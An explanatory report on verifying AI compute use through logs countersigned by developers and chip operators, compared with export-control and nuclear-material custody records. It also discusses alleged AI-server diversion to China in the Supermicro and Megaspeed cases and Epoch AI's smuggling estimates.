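# Countersigned logs for verifying how much an AI system has run, compared with export-control custody records

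## What is a countersigned deployment log, and what would it be used to check?

A countersigned deployment log is a record of the computing work behind an AI system, signed by both the company that used the chips and a second party in a position to know how that company used them, usually the business that runs the chips. Each entry covers one job and lists the chips it ran on, when it started and ended, and whom it ran for. The second signature means an outsider doesn't have to rely on the first company's word alone. Similarly, exporters, carriers and warehouses each document a shipment of controlled goods as it passes through their hands, and an inspector can compare the papers. How well that practice transfers to computation is an open question.

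The developer is the company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains or deploys the AI system and declares how much it has run. The operator runs the chips, as Microsoft and Amazon do when they rent out computing capacity. Some companies are both, such as Google, which develops models and runs them in its own datacentres. The verifier is the regulator, treaty body or auditor that has to decide whether a declaration is true.

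Developers use AI chips mainly for training, which adjusts a model's numerical parameters over weeks or months on thousands of chips, and for inference, which runs the trained model to answer requests. A deployment log can cover both, despite its name. The simplest unit for either is the chip-hour, one AI chip in use for one hour. Legal thresholds generally count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, because a new chip does far more computation in an hour than an old one. Converting chip-hours to FLOP requires the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that peak a workload achieves.

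Actions are counted separately from compute. An action is a step the AI system takes, such as calling a software tool or sending a request to an outside website. A system that books travel may take dozens of actions but use much less compute than one that works through a hard proof without taking any. The total also depends on what the person counting treats as one step.

### A sample entry

Countersigned deployment logs have no standard format yet. The entry below is invented, but most of its fields resemble what a cloud company already records to schedule jobs and send invoices.

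| Field | Sample value | Who could know it to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Job identifier | T-2026-11-0417 | The operator, whose scheduling software issues it |
| Chip identifiers | 4,096 serial numbers at one site | The operator, or an inspector who reads the serial numbers in the racks |
| Start and end | 2 November 2026, 00:00, to 16 November 2026, 00:00 | Both the developer and the operator |
| Customer | Developer A, research account | The operator knows who pays; perhaps only the customer knows who benefits |
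| Declared purpose | Further training of model M | The developer |
| Developer's signature | Covers all the fields above | Anyone with the developer's public key can check who signed |
| Operator's signature | Covers the same fields and the developer's signature | Anyone with the operator's public key can check who signed |

The entry amounts to about 1.4 million chip-hours. On chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation, that is roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

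The operator can vouch for the chips and the times from its own systems, although the times show only when the customer held the chips, which may have sat idle. The customer field is less reliable. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that buyers who want to evade export controls often hide behind shell companies, so an operator may sign a misleading name in good faith. The declared purpose is the least reliable of these fields, because a cloud customer does not normally show the operator its code or data. The operator's signature beside "further training of model M" means little more than that the customer gave this description. A careful design would therefore specify which fields each signer vouches for. Otherwise, a verifier may assume that both signers vouch for every field.

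### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification in nearly the same way. A verifier has to establish that the declared uses of large-scale compute are what the developer claims and comply with the rules, and that no undeclared uses exist. They divide the second task into accounting for all the work done in known datacentres and making sure that nobody has a hidden one.

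A countersignature is mainly evidence that a log entry is correct. An operator that checks an entry against its own scheduling records before signing confirms, as far as it can tell, that the job took place as described. If the developer never enters a job, the operator has nothing to sign and the verifier sees no gap in the log. Cryptographically linking each entry to the one before can expose a later deletion, but not a job that nobody entered.

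An operator could also sign a monthly total for each customer, stating that it covers all of the customer's use of that operator's machines. A developer could still stay under a limit by spreading its work over several cloud companies, so Avellar and Grunewald think an audit of cloud usage would probably need a platform on which providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Even that platform would miss chips that the developer owns and keeps in an undeclared building.

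The better evidence of completeness comes from counting chips. In compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe it in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a datacentre keeps a registry of its chips' activities, the verifier checks the registry, and the datacentre then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. For *N* chips over *T* hours, the remainder is

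*unexplained chip-hours = N × T − verified chip-hours*

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips. Over a 30-day month they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, of which the verifier confirms 7 million. At a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second per chip, the remaining 200,000 chip-hours yield at most 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in some American legislation. But a dozen such sites with the same gap every month would leave slightly more than 10^26 FLOP unexplained over a year. This matters because, as Scher and Thiergart warn, techniques for training across many locations could let groups of about 5,000 chips carry out one large run together.

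In this calculation, the countersigned entries supply only the number of verified chip-hours. The number of chips has to come from another source, such as an inspection or sales records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method that does not depend on honest signers inside the datacentre. The verifier takes a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving, and the developer must later produce declared workloads that match it. This method also does not account for chips that the verifier does not know about.

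### Ceilings, floors and plain reports

How much either property matters depends on what the number is used for, because that determines whether a dishonest developer would want to overstate or understate it.

A ceiling is a threshold or cap on compute. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. This includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. A verifier would have to add up many jobs, perhaps over years and at several operators. The sample entry above would be about one-fiftieth of the total, if it really was further training of model M. If the developer had labelled the same job as inference, or as work on another model, it would not count at all, and the declared purpose is the part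 of the entry that the operator is least able to confirm.

Avellar and Grunewald describe another kind of ceiling, a condition on chip exports that limits how much FLOP a foreign cloud company may supply to customers outside the United States. Here the operator is the regulated party, so its signature on the log no longer comes from an outsider. A ceiling can also be zero. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a company that runs simulations on many AI chips and wants to prove that it did no AI work on them in a particular month. It would combine receipts, which are records of individual workloads backed by secure hardware, until they accounted for the whole month. Any ceiling gives those subject to it a reason to leave work out, so the verifier most needs evidence that the log is complete, which is what a countersignature does least to provide.

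A floor is a promise to spend at least a certain amount of compute on something. The best-known case is OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team, which it announced in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI disbanded it. That month Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to that much compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Baker and colleagues cite Kahn's reporting as evidence that leading AI companies have sometimes fallen short of their commitments to invest in safety.

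Outsiders learned of the shortfall because people talked to a journalist. A countersigned log might have shown it earlier. A countersignature is more useful for checking a floor than a ceiling, because a developer that has to meet a floor has a reason to overstate its use, and the operator can refuse to sign for chip-hours it never supplied. In OpenAI's case, the operator could have confirmed how many chip-hours went to the team's account, but could hardly have confirmed that the team spent them on alignment research. A log couldn't have settled how to calculate the 20%. According to Kahn's sources, the company had never made clear whether the team would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or most of the total at the end. Checking the pledge would also have required a figure for the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which depends more on contracts and purchases than on jobs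 run.

A plain report sets neither a maximum nor a minimum. A regulator might want to track how much inference a company runs each quarter, or how many actions its systems take. The motive to cheat is weaker and harder to predict than when there is a limit, since the same company may want to look large to investors and small to regulators. Consistent definitions probably matter more here than a second signature, especially for actions, because changing what counts as one step could double the total.

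### How far such logs exist

No regime in force appears to require a continuous record of jobs that the developer signs, the operator countersigns and a verifier can inspect. The idea combines parts from different sources. Cloud companies keep allocation and billing records for their own purposes. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing those records to establish how much compute each customer received. They classify the audits as "novel", meaning that nobody currently uses them to verify export controls, and rate their likely effectiveness as medium. The auditors could be officials of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces these controls, or private firms that the bureau accredits, but no accreditation system exists yet. Compute accounting and hardware receipts come from research on treaties, and much of that work is further from being usable. Scher and Thiergart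 judged in 2024 that most of the mechanisms they surveyed needed years of research and development first.

Existing laws do not require countersigned deployment logs. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), describes the rules that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act comes somewhat closer. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and it requires the developer to document the computation used. The developer prepares that document itself, and no operator signs it.

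*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three frontier AI bills that were pending in the US Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The July version had a compute threshold but no way to measure whether it had been met. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists published safety frameworks, registration, annual audits and incident reports, but no compute log and no role for the operator. The July bill's heavier duties depended on revenue and on AI spending of at least $1 billion or $10 billion over three years, which financial auditors already know how to check. The bill did require auditors to be independent, in that a large developer could not hire one if either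 had a financial interest in the other.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and would have independent organisations do the checking. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Its sponsors also promise safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, an announcement from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026). Neither that announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions a compute log or an operator's countersignature in any of the bills. Not every proposal would have a use for such a log. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, a separate bill, defines frontier models by what they can do and sets no compute threshold, as the law firm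 King & Spalding explains in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

Such a log would most likely find a use under a provision of the SAFE AI Act that Hashim and colleagues highlight. The provision would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious of those inputs, and somebody would have to measure it to check that a company was keeping to its limit. Hashim and colleagues say most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

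## How are controlled goods documented as they pass from hand to hand?

A custody record for controlled goods is a set of documents showing who sold an item, who carried it, who received it and what the recipient agreed to do with it. In the United States, most commercial goods with possible military uses, including AI chips, come under the Export Administration Regulations. A licensed shipment under these rules produces half a dozen documents. No single party signs all of them, and an inspector who wants the full record has to collect them from several companies and compare them.

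### One licensed shipment, from order to use

Suppose an American manufacturer sells 50 computers to a weather institute in mainland China, and the computers need an export licence. The manufacturer applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security and names the buyer, the end user, any intermediaries and the intended use. Under *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the bureau's regulations on licensing, officials consider how reliable each party is, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the application. Officials can order a pre-licence check to confirm who the recipient is and whether the application is accurate. If the Chinese government prevents the check, officials take that into account. The licence covers only the parties and the use in the application and caps the number of computers. If the manufacturer lied or concealed a material fact,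 the licence is void from the day the bureau issued it, so anything already shipped under it presumably went out unlicensed.

The sale also needs an end-user statement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *People's Republic of China (PRC) End-User Statement* requires one for any licensed computers going to mainland China, whatever they cost, and for most other licensed goods worth more than $50,000 in total. The importer signs it, and an official of China's Ministry of Commerce signs and seals it. It lists the end user, the end use, and the quantity and value of the goods. Nobody may alter it afterwards. According to *Support documents for evaluation of foreign parties in license applications*, in the US government's online text of federal regulations (the eCFR), the manufacturer can normally apply for the licence before it has the statement but must hold a copy before it ships. The bureau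 treats the statement as only one factor in its decision. The manufacturer must disclose anything it knows that is inconsistent with the statement, and anyone who supplies false information or hides a material fact risks administrative or criminal action.

Buyers in most other countries don't routinely sign anything comparable. The usual document there is a statement from the company receiving the goods and from the purchaser, if that is a different company. The eCFR's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* makes it mandatory only for certain major military equipment, although the bureau can ask for one in other cases. The signer must personally know the facts and have the power to control how the company uses the goods. Rules the bureau issued in 2026 add conditions for advanced AI chips.

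Before the computers leave, the manufacturer or its agent files an electronic declaration with the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Clearance Requirements and Authorities* makes whoever files it responsible for its truth, accuracy and completeness, unless they can show they reasonably relied on information from others. The declaration has to cite the licence and describe the goods in the same words as the licence. Officials can open the crates to check the contents, quantity and value against the declaration. They can also stop the loading or order the carrier to bring the goods back.

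A false declaration may violate the regulations. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows fines of up to $1 million for a wilful violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties do not require proof of intent and can reach $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The same law covers misstatements in the other documents described here.

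The manufacturer prints a destination control statement on the commercial invoice, a standard notice that the buyer may not resell or transfer the goods to anyone else without permission. The exporter doesn't sign the notice separately, and the buyer doesn't have to sign to confirm having read it. The notice used to appear on the carrier's papers as well. Jurist's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* reproduces the proposal to remove it from them, and the current rule mentions only the invoice. The licence holder must also send any specific licence conditions in writing to the parties they bind, and must obtain a written acknowledgement if the licence calls for one.

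The airline carries the crates under an air waybill, the equivalent of a ship's bill of lading. Lexaris, a legal database, defines it as a contract of carriage that the shipper, its agent or the carrier may draw up. Its details must be consistent with the licence, and nobody may issue one for delivery to a country that the licence does not cover. The Census Bureau's *Foreign Trade Regulations* also provide for a note on the waybill showing that the exporter has filed the declaration, so an inspector can match the two. An air waybill is weak evidence of what was in the crates, because a carrier usually counts and weighs packages without opening them. The carrier's duties begin mainly when something goes wrong. If the plane has to unload in another country where the computers would need a licence, the carrier must keep them out of the local market and tell the manufacturer and the Bureau of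 Industry and Security. A carrier that discovers a violation must report it immediately.

The manufacturer must keep the licence, the supporting documents and the shipping records. The required period has long been five years. The bureau can also demand records from the carrier, the buyer and the end user.

The last step is a post-shipment verification, a visit to the end user after delivery. An American official, often an export control officer based at an embassy, asks to see the computers, compares them with the licence and the shipping papers, and finds out how the institute is using them. In mainland China the visit depends on the cooperation of the Ministry of Commerce, which also issued the end-user statement. Most shipments never lead to a visit. If officials can't establish that a recipient is genuine, the bureau can put it on its Unverified List. Exporters then have to file a declaration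 for every physical shipment of controlled goods, however small, that involves that recipient.

### How much of this is countersigning?

Very little of it is. The table gives the signatures on each document in the sale to the weather institute.

| Document | Who signs, files or issues it | Second party's contribution to the same document |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | The bureau, relying on the manufacturer's application | Written acknowledgement of conditions, if the licence requires it |
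| End-user statement | The importer | Signature and seal of China's Ministry of Commerce |
| Export declaration | The manufacturer or its agent | None |
| Invoice with destination control statement | The manufacturer | None |
| Air waybill | The manufacturer, its agent or the airline | At most, the airline's acceptance of the packages |
| Post-shipment verification report | The official who makes the visit | None |

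Only the end-user statement routinely carries signatures from two parties, both on the buyer's side of the sale. Each party answers for its own document. The airline doesn't sign the manufacturer's declaration, and the institute doesn't sign the air waybill to confirm that the manufacturer described the computers correctly.

Comparing separate papers can still expose a lie. If the declaration is for 50 computers and the institute's receiving records show 40, somebody has to explain the difference. But an inspector first has to obtain both papers, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems because the details may come from the same source. The manufacturer supplies the product description that the importer uses to apply for the end-user statement, and it normally gives the agent and the airline the same details, so four matching documents may contain one company's claim copied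 four times. The independent evidence comes from the official who opens a crate at the airport or visits the institute.

### Certificates with several signers

American arms exports have something closer to a countersigned record. The U.S. Department of State's *Instructions for DSP-83* (2005) describe a nontransfer and use certificate for classified items and "significant military equipment", a legal category of especially sensitive arms. According to the text of the regulation on FindLaw, the department does not issue a licence for these goods until it has the completed form.

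The foreign buyer, the foreign end user and the American applicant sign the DSP-83, and an official of the foreign government also signs if the State Department asks. For manufacturing and technical assistance agreements that involve classified articles, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nontransfer and use assurances* (2024) normally requires the foreign government to sign or give the same assurances in a diplomatic note. A bank or freight company can't sign as the end user.

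Each signature covers something different. The buyer certifies that it is importing the goods for the named end user, that it won't resell them elsewhere, and that the facts on the form are true as far as it knows. The end user certifies that it is the end user and accepts limits on transfers. The foreign government promises not to authorise a re-export without American approval. The applicant signs last and certifies only that it changed nothing after the others signed. An older version of the bureau's form for consignees, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 3 to Part 748*, ends with the same limited certification by the exporter.

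Each signature block on the DSP-83 has its own wording, so a second signature does not appear to vouch for every field. But the form is a poor record of custody. Everyone who signs it does so before the department issues the licence, so the signatures cover intentions and an order. The carrier never signs, and no one signs again when the goods arrive.

Delivery verification fills part of that gap. It belongs to an older system in which the importing country's government first endorsed an import certificate to confirm that it knew of the planned purchase, and customs officials later certified that the goods had arrived. Because a customs officer has no stake in the sale and certifies something that has already happened, this is about the closest export control comes to a disinterested countersignature.

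The United States has largely abandoned the system for its own exports. In a final rule in the Federal Register (2015), the bureau stopped requiring either document for licence applications, saying the system had "limited utility" and burdened exporters. One commenter objected that an import certificate committed the foreign government to take responsibility for later exports. The bureau replied that the certificate only notified that government of a planned import. If so, many people could easily have mistaken the certificate for a stronger government endorsement than it was. The bureau kept requiring a few import documents, including certificates for firearms going to countries in the Organization of American States.

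The procedure still exists for goods coming into the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 748*, which was still in the regulations in August 2026, a foreign government may make its export licence conditional on proof of delivery. The American importer fills in a certificate, US customs certifies only that the goods have entered the country, and the importer sends the original certificate to the foreign supplier. If the importer resells the goods before they arrive, it must get the new buyer to accept the same obligations in writing and to pass them on to any later buyer. The bureau's *BIS forms* page still lists the certificate.

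### Two entries for one shipment of uranium

Nuclear material has the strictest records of this kind, because plants measure what they send and receive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Instructions for Completing Nuclear Material Transaction Reports* (2020) explain how American licensees fill in Form 741. Licensees must report transactions in plutonium or enriched uranium that involve at least one gram of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235.

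The shipper enters the quantity and sends the form to a national database, with a copy to the receiver, by the close of the next working day. The receiver has ten days from delivery to file its own report. It uses one code if it has measured the material and another if it is accepting the shipper's figures. A third code confirms that the shipment has arrived and lets the receiver postpone measurement for up to 45 days for highly enriched uranium or 60 days for low-enriched uranium. An auditor can therefore tell from the code whether the receiver's figure is new evidence or a copy of the shipper's. Reports between the same two sites must carry consecutive numbers, so a missing number points to a missing report, but this doesn't help if neither site reports the transfer.

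Signatures play a small part, because companies have to file electronically and an authorised official signs only paper forms. The protection comes from having separate quantities from the shipper and the receiver. The shipper also needs the receiver's agreement to delete its figures or replace them in full.

Sometimes, though, one party supplies the data for both halves of the record. For exports, the national database generates the receiver's entry from the shipper's data, unless there is a significant difference to report. An American importer enters both the foreign shipper's data and its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, partly compensates for this by matching American reports with those of other countries.

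When both sites do measure, the gap between their results is the shipper-receiver difference:

*shipper-receiver difference = shipper's measured quantity − receiver's measured quantity*

Suppose the shipper measures 40.00 kg of material, give or take 0.06 kg, and the receiver measures 39.95 kg, give or take 0.08 kg. Both margins are at the 95% level, as is standard for limits of error on Form 741. If the two errors are independent, their combined margin is the square root of 0.06² + 0.08², or 0.10 kg. The difference of 0.05 kg is within that margin and could easily be measurement error. A difference of 0.20 kg would be hard to explain that way. The sites must resolve statistically significant differences and correct the cause. Separate regulations define what counts as significant for different kinds of material. The sites can measure again and check the seals, gross weights and item numbers.

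### The material balance

Comparing shipments would not reveal a theft inside a plant. For that, the plant periodically counts everything it has and compares the result with its books:

*unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing count*

If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 40 kg, ships 35 kg and then counts 104 kg, the balance is

*100 + 40 − 35 − 104 = 1 kg*

The books show 105 kg, 1 kg more than the physical count. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this gap the inventory difference. Someone may have stolen the missing kilogram, but it could also be stuck in the pipes, or a measurement may have been slightly inaccurate.

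To choose between these explanations, the plant has to know how accurate its measurements are. Suppose each of the four figures has a standard error of 0.2 kg and the errors are independent. The standard error of the balance is then the square root of 4 × 0.2², or 0.4 kg. If the alarm is set at two standard errors, the plant investigates any discrepancy above 0.8 kg, so it would investigate the missing kilogram. If each figure had a standard error of 0.3 kg instead, the alarm level would be 1.2 kg and the plant would not investigate.

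Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but lets more real losses go undetected, and only better measurement can reduce both. With the alarm set at two standard errors, a plant that has lost nothing will still trigger an alarm in about one balance in 44, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution. At three standard errors that falls to about one in 740, but a thief who takes exactly the alarm quantity, now 1.2 kg in the first example, has an even chance of going unnoticed.

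The problem grows with the size of the plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error of 1% of that amount, the uncertainty is 80 kg. The IAEA's planning figure for the plutonium needed to make a first bomb is 8 kg. The annual balance alone could not rule out a serious theft at such a plant, so inspectors would also need cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

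A series of balances reveals more than a single balance because each closing count becomes the next period's opening stock. If the plant overcounts by 0.5 kg in March, the March balance comes out 0.5 kg too low and the next one 0.5 kg too high, so the errors cancel when the balances are added. A thief who takes 0.3 kg every month leaves a growing total shortfall, even if no single month's loss triggers an alarm. Errors in receipts and shipments don't cancel this way, so a badly calibrated scale can look like a slow theft.

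### Something left to count

The arithmetic of a balance can't reveal a false closing count. In the example, a plant manager who took the missing kilogram could report 105 kg instead of 104, and the unaccounted material would be zero. An inspector can catch this only because the 104 kg is still there to weigh. Likewise, an official can find the 50 computers at the weather institute months after delivery and compare their serial numbers with papers that the institute had no part in writing. Export-control paperwork relies on durable objects that someone outside the transaction can inspect and recount.

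The records are weaker for material that does not last. As reactor fuel burns, its uranium-235 decreases and plutonium builds up. The operator reports these changes on Form 741 as a one-party transaction, often using computer calculations, and no receiver enters a second figure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats radioactive decay and measured discards in much the same way.

Export controls also require less paperwork when nothing physical moves. If the manufacturer sends the weather institute a controlled program over the internet instead of shipping it computers, it may still need a licence, but the Bureau of Industry and Security does not set a quantity limit as it does for goods. The eCFR exempts software from the usual end-user statement, and an electronic export needs no export declaration. An official who visited the institute a year later might find one copy of the program but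 could not tell from it how many others the institute had made.

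## How have these records held up when a handler wanted to cheat?

Prosecutors and journalists have described schemes in which AI chips worth billions of dollars apparently went to China while the paperwork showed them in Southeast Asia. AI servers should be among the easier goods to track, because they are bulky and expensive and have serial numbers. Much of this evidence is allegation. The largest case has not reached trial, and the second largest comes from reporters rather than prosecutors.

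### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American server manufacturer, with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States and defraud the government. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors describe as a "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant.

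The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how servers were allegedly diverted to China. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers for Chinese customers and had executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its Taiwan facilities and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 then used a logistics firm to repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. False documents naming Company-1 as the end user got the orders through Supermicro's internal approval.

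Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That figure is the value of the sales, though news reports often give it as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors allege that most of those servers went to China, but they give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they allege at least $510 million worth went there.

As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious enough to put holds on shipments and start audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of helping Company-1 control what auditors could see, arranging for a "friendly" auditor, and helping to produce false leases to make it seem that Company-1 had enough datacentre space. The Next Web's *The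 dummy server and the chip war* adds an allegation that one company auditor who should have been at an inspection was elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense.

The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers, which were non-working replicas, for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025. Prosecutors say the conspirators staged thousands of dummies in total and reused some for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly lied to the Commerce officer about servers that had already gone to China. The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether the officer believed it.

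Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists four counts, the three from March and one of conspiring to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pleaded under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the court moved Liaw's trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea establishes his own guilt on the four counts but does not prove the allegations against Liaw and Chang.

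### Where the checks failed

If the allegations are true, the dummy servers deceived inspectors because the serial numbers were on stickers. An inspector who only compares stickers with shipping papers can't tell whether the stickers are still on the original servers. The replicas did not run, so an inspector could presumably have exposed one by switching it on or by trying to read a chip's serial number electronically.

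Testing thousands of servers that way would be slow, but a modest random sample would usually be enough. If one server in ten is a dummy, an inspector who tests 22 has about a 90% chance of finding at least one:

*1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90*

If nearly all the servers are dummies, the first test will probably find one. This assumes that the inspector picks which servers to test. A host who picks them can leave out the dummies, so the allegation that Chang managed the auditors' access matters as much as the hair dryer.

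The false leases dealt with the separate question of where Company-1 could be running so much equipment. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the sales at roughly 80,000 chips, which would take something over 100 megawatts to run. A lease supplied by the tenant is only the tenant's own claim, but a landlord or an electricity supplier could have told an auditor whether Company-1 had anything like that capacity.

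An earlier review also missed the alleged scheme. In 2024 the accounting firm EY resigned as Supermicro's auditor, and a board member, Susie Giordano, led an internal investigation. She examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to get around export controls. Gerut (2026) points out in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that the dates in the court records suggest the diversion was under way at the time. If one transaction in 20 were a diversion, a random sample of 11 would include none 57% of the time. A bigger sample might not have helped much, because the documents for a diverted shipment allegedly looked the same as those for a genuine one.

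A second internal investigation ended in August 2026. Supermicro (2026) announced that the investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, and that the company had not "directly sold" controlled products to known restricted parties. The second finding does not rule out sales through a front company, which lets a restricted party obtain products without buying directly from the manufacturer. The company also dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct.

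FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, describes the case as a clear failure of self-policing. That seems right about the holds, since compliance staff stopped shipments and two people on the commercial side of the business allegedly got them moving again. It explains less about the December inspection, because the Commerce officer had no stake in the sale and the conspirators still prepared for the visit with the same dummies. An independent inspector would have had no reason to ignore signs of cheating, but could still have been misled by a false sticker.

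The Justice Department did not explain in its release what first alerted investigators. Epoch AI notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had placed a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the charges became public, so officials already suspected something. The most specific evidence prosecutors describe is the camera footage and the encrypted messages, neither of which is part of a custody record. In the messages, the defendants allegedly discussed quantities, Chinese delivery addresses and ways to deceive the compliance team.

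### Comparing two records

The evidence about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, comes from comparing imports with a count of what was in its datacentres. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from its founding in 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed's equipment across its sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI uses these figures in its own estimate. The arithmetic is the material balance from nuclear accounting in its simplest form:

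*136,000 imported − 86,000 counted = 50,000 unaccounted for*

That is 37% of the imports. Measurement error can't explain 50,000 missing chips the way it can explain a missing kilogram of plutonium in a large plant. But some of the chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia did not visit, and Megaspeed could have sold some lawfully. Epoch AI treats the case as much weaker evidence than the Supermicro indictment, and its range for the value of diverted Megaspeed chips starts at zero.

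Nvidia has a stake in the count because it profits from selling chips that end up with Megaspeed. But a supplier that wanted to protect its customer would be more likely to count too many chips than too few, which makes the shortfall more credible. In September 2026 C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, reported that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Such ties would suggest a possible motive, but they are not evidence of where the chips went.

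American officials had been worried for some time about chips passing through Malaysia. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025).

C4ADS later used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also searched about six months of Chinese government records and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, apparently without much effort to keep the purchases out of the records. But the 50 shipments were worth about $13.4 million, roughly 0.5% of what Company-1 spent. C4ADS counted only chips that the available documents named explicitly, and says its figures almost certainly understate the total. The method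 works only when someone has recorded what a shipment contains, and the Supermicro defendants allegedly had the markings removed from the boxes.

### How much has reached China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved computing capacity equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI converts each chip model into H100-equivalents by the number of 8-bit operations the chip performs per second. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity. The estimate, published in April 2026, excludes chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent over the internet, a practice American rules generally allowed at the time.

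The figure combines two calculations. One starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other with the black market inside China.

| Approach | Starting evidence | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Indictments and press investigations of missing or diverted chips | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | Number of sellers in China and how many chips each sells | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
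| Combined | A weighted average of the two | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The diversion estimate works roughly like this:

*total smuggled = alleged diversions × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected*

The alleged diversions come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, but nobody knows what share of diversions is detected. Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of 25% and a range of 10% to 80% (one of its notes gives the upper end as 60%), guided partly by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimated total depends heavily on this rate. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really did reach China, the total diverted there would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 800,000 at 25%, and 2 million at 10%.

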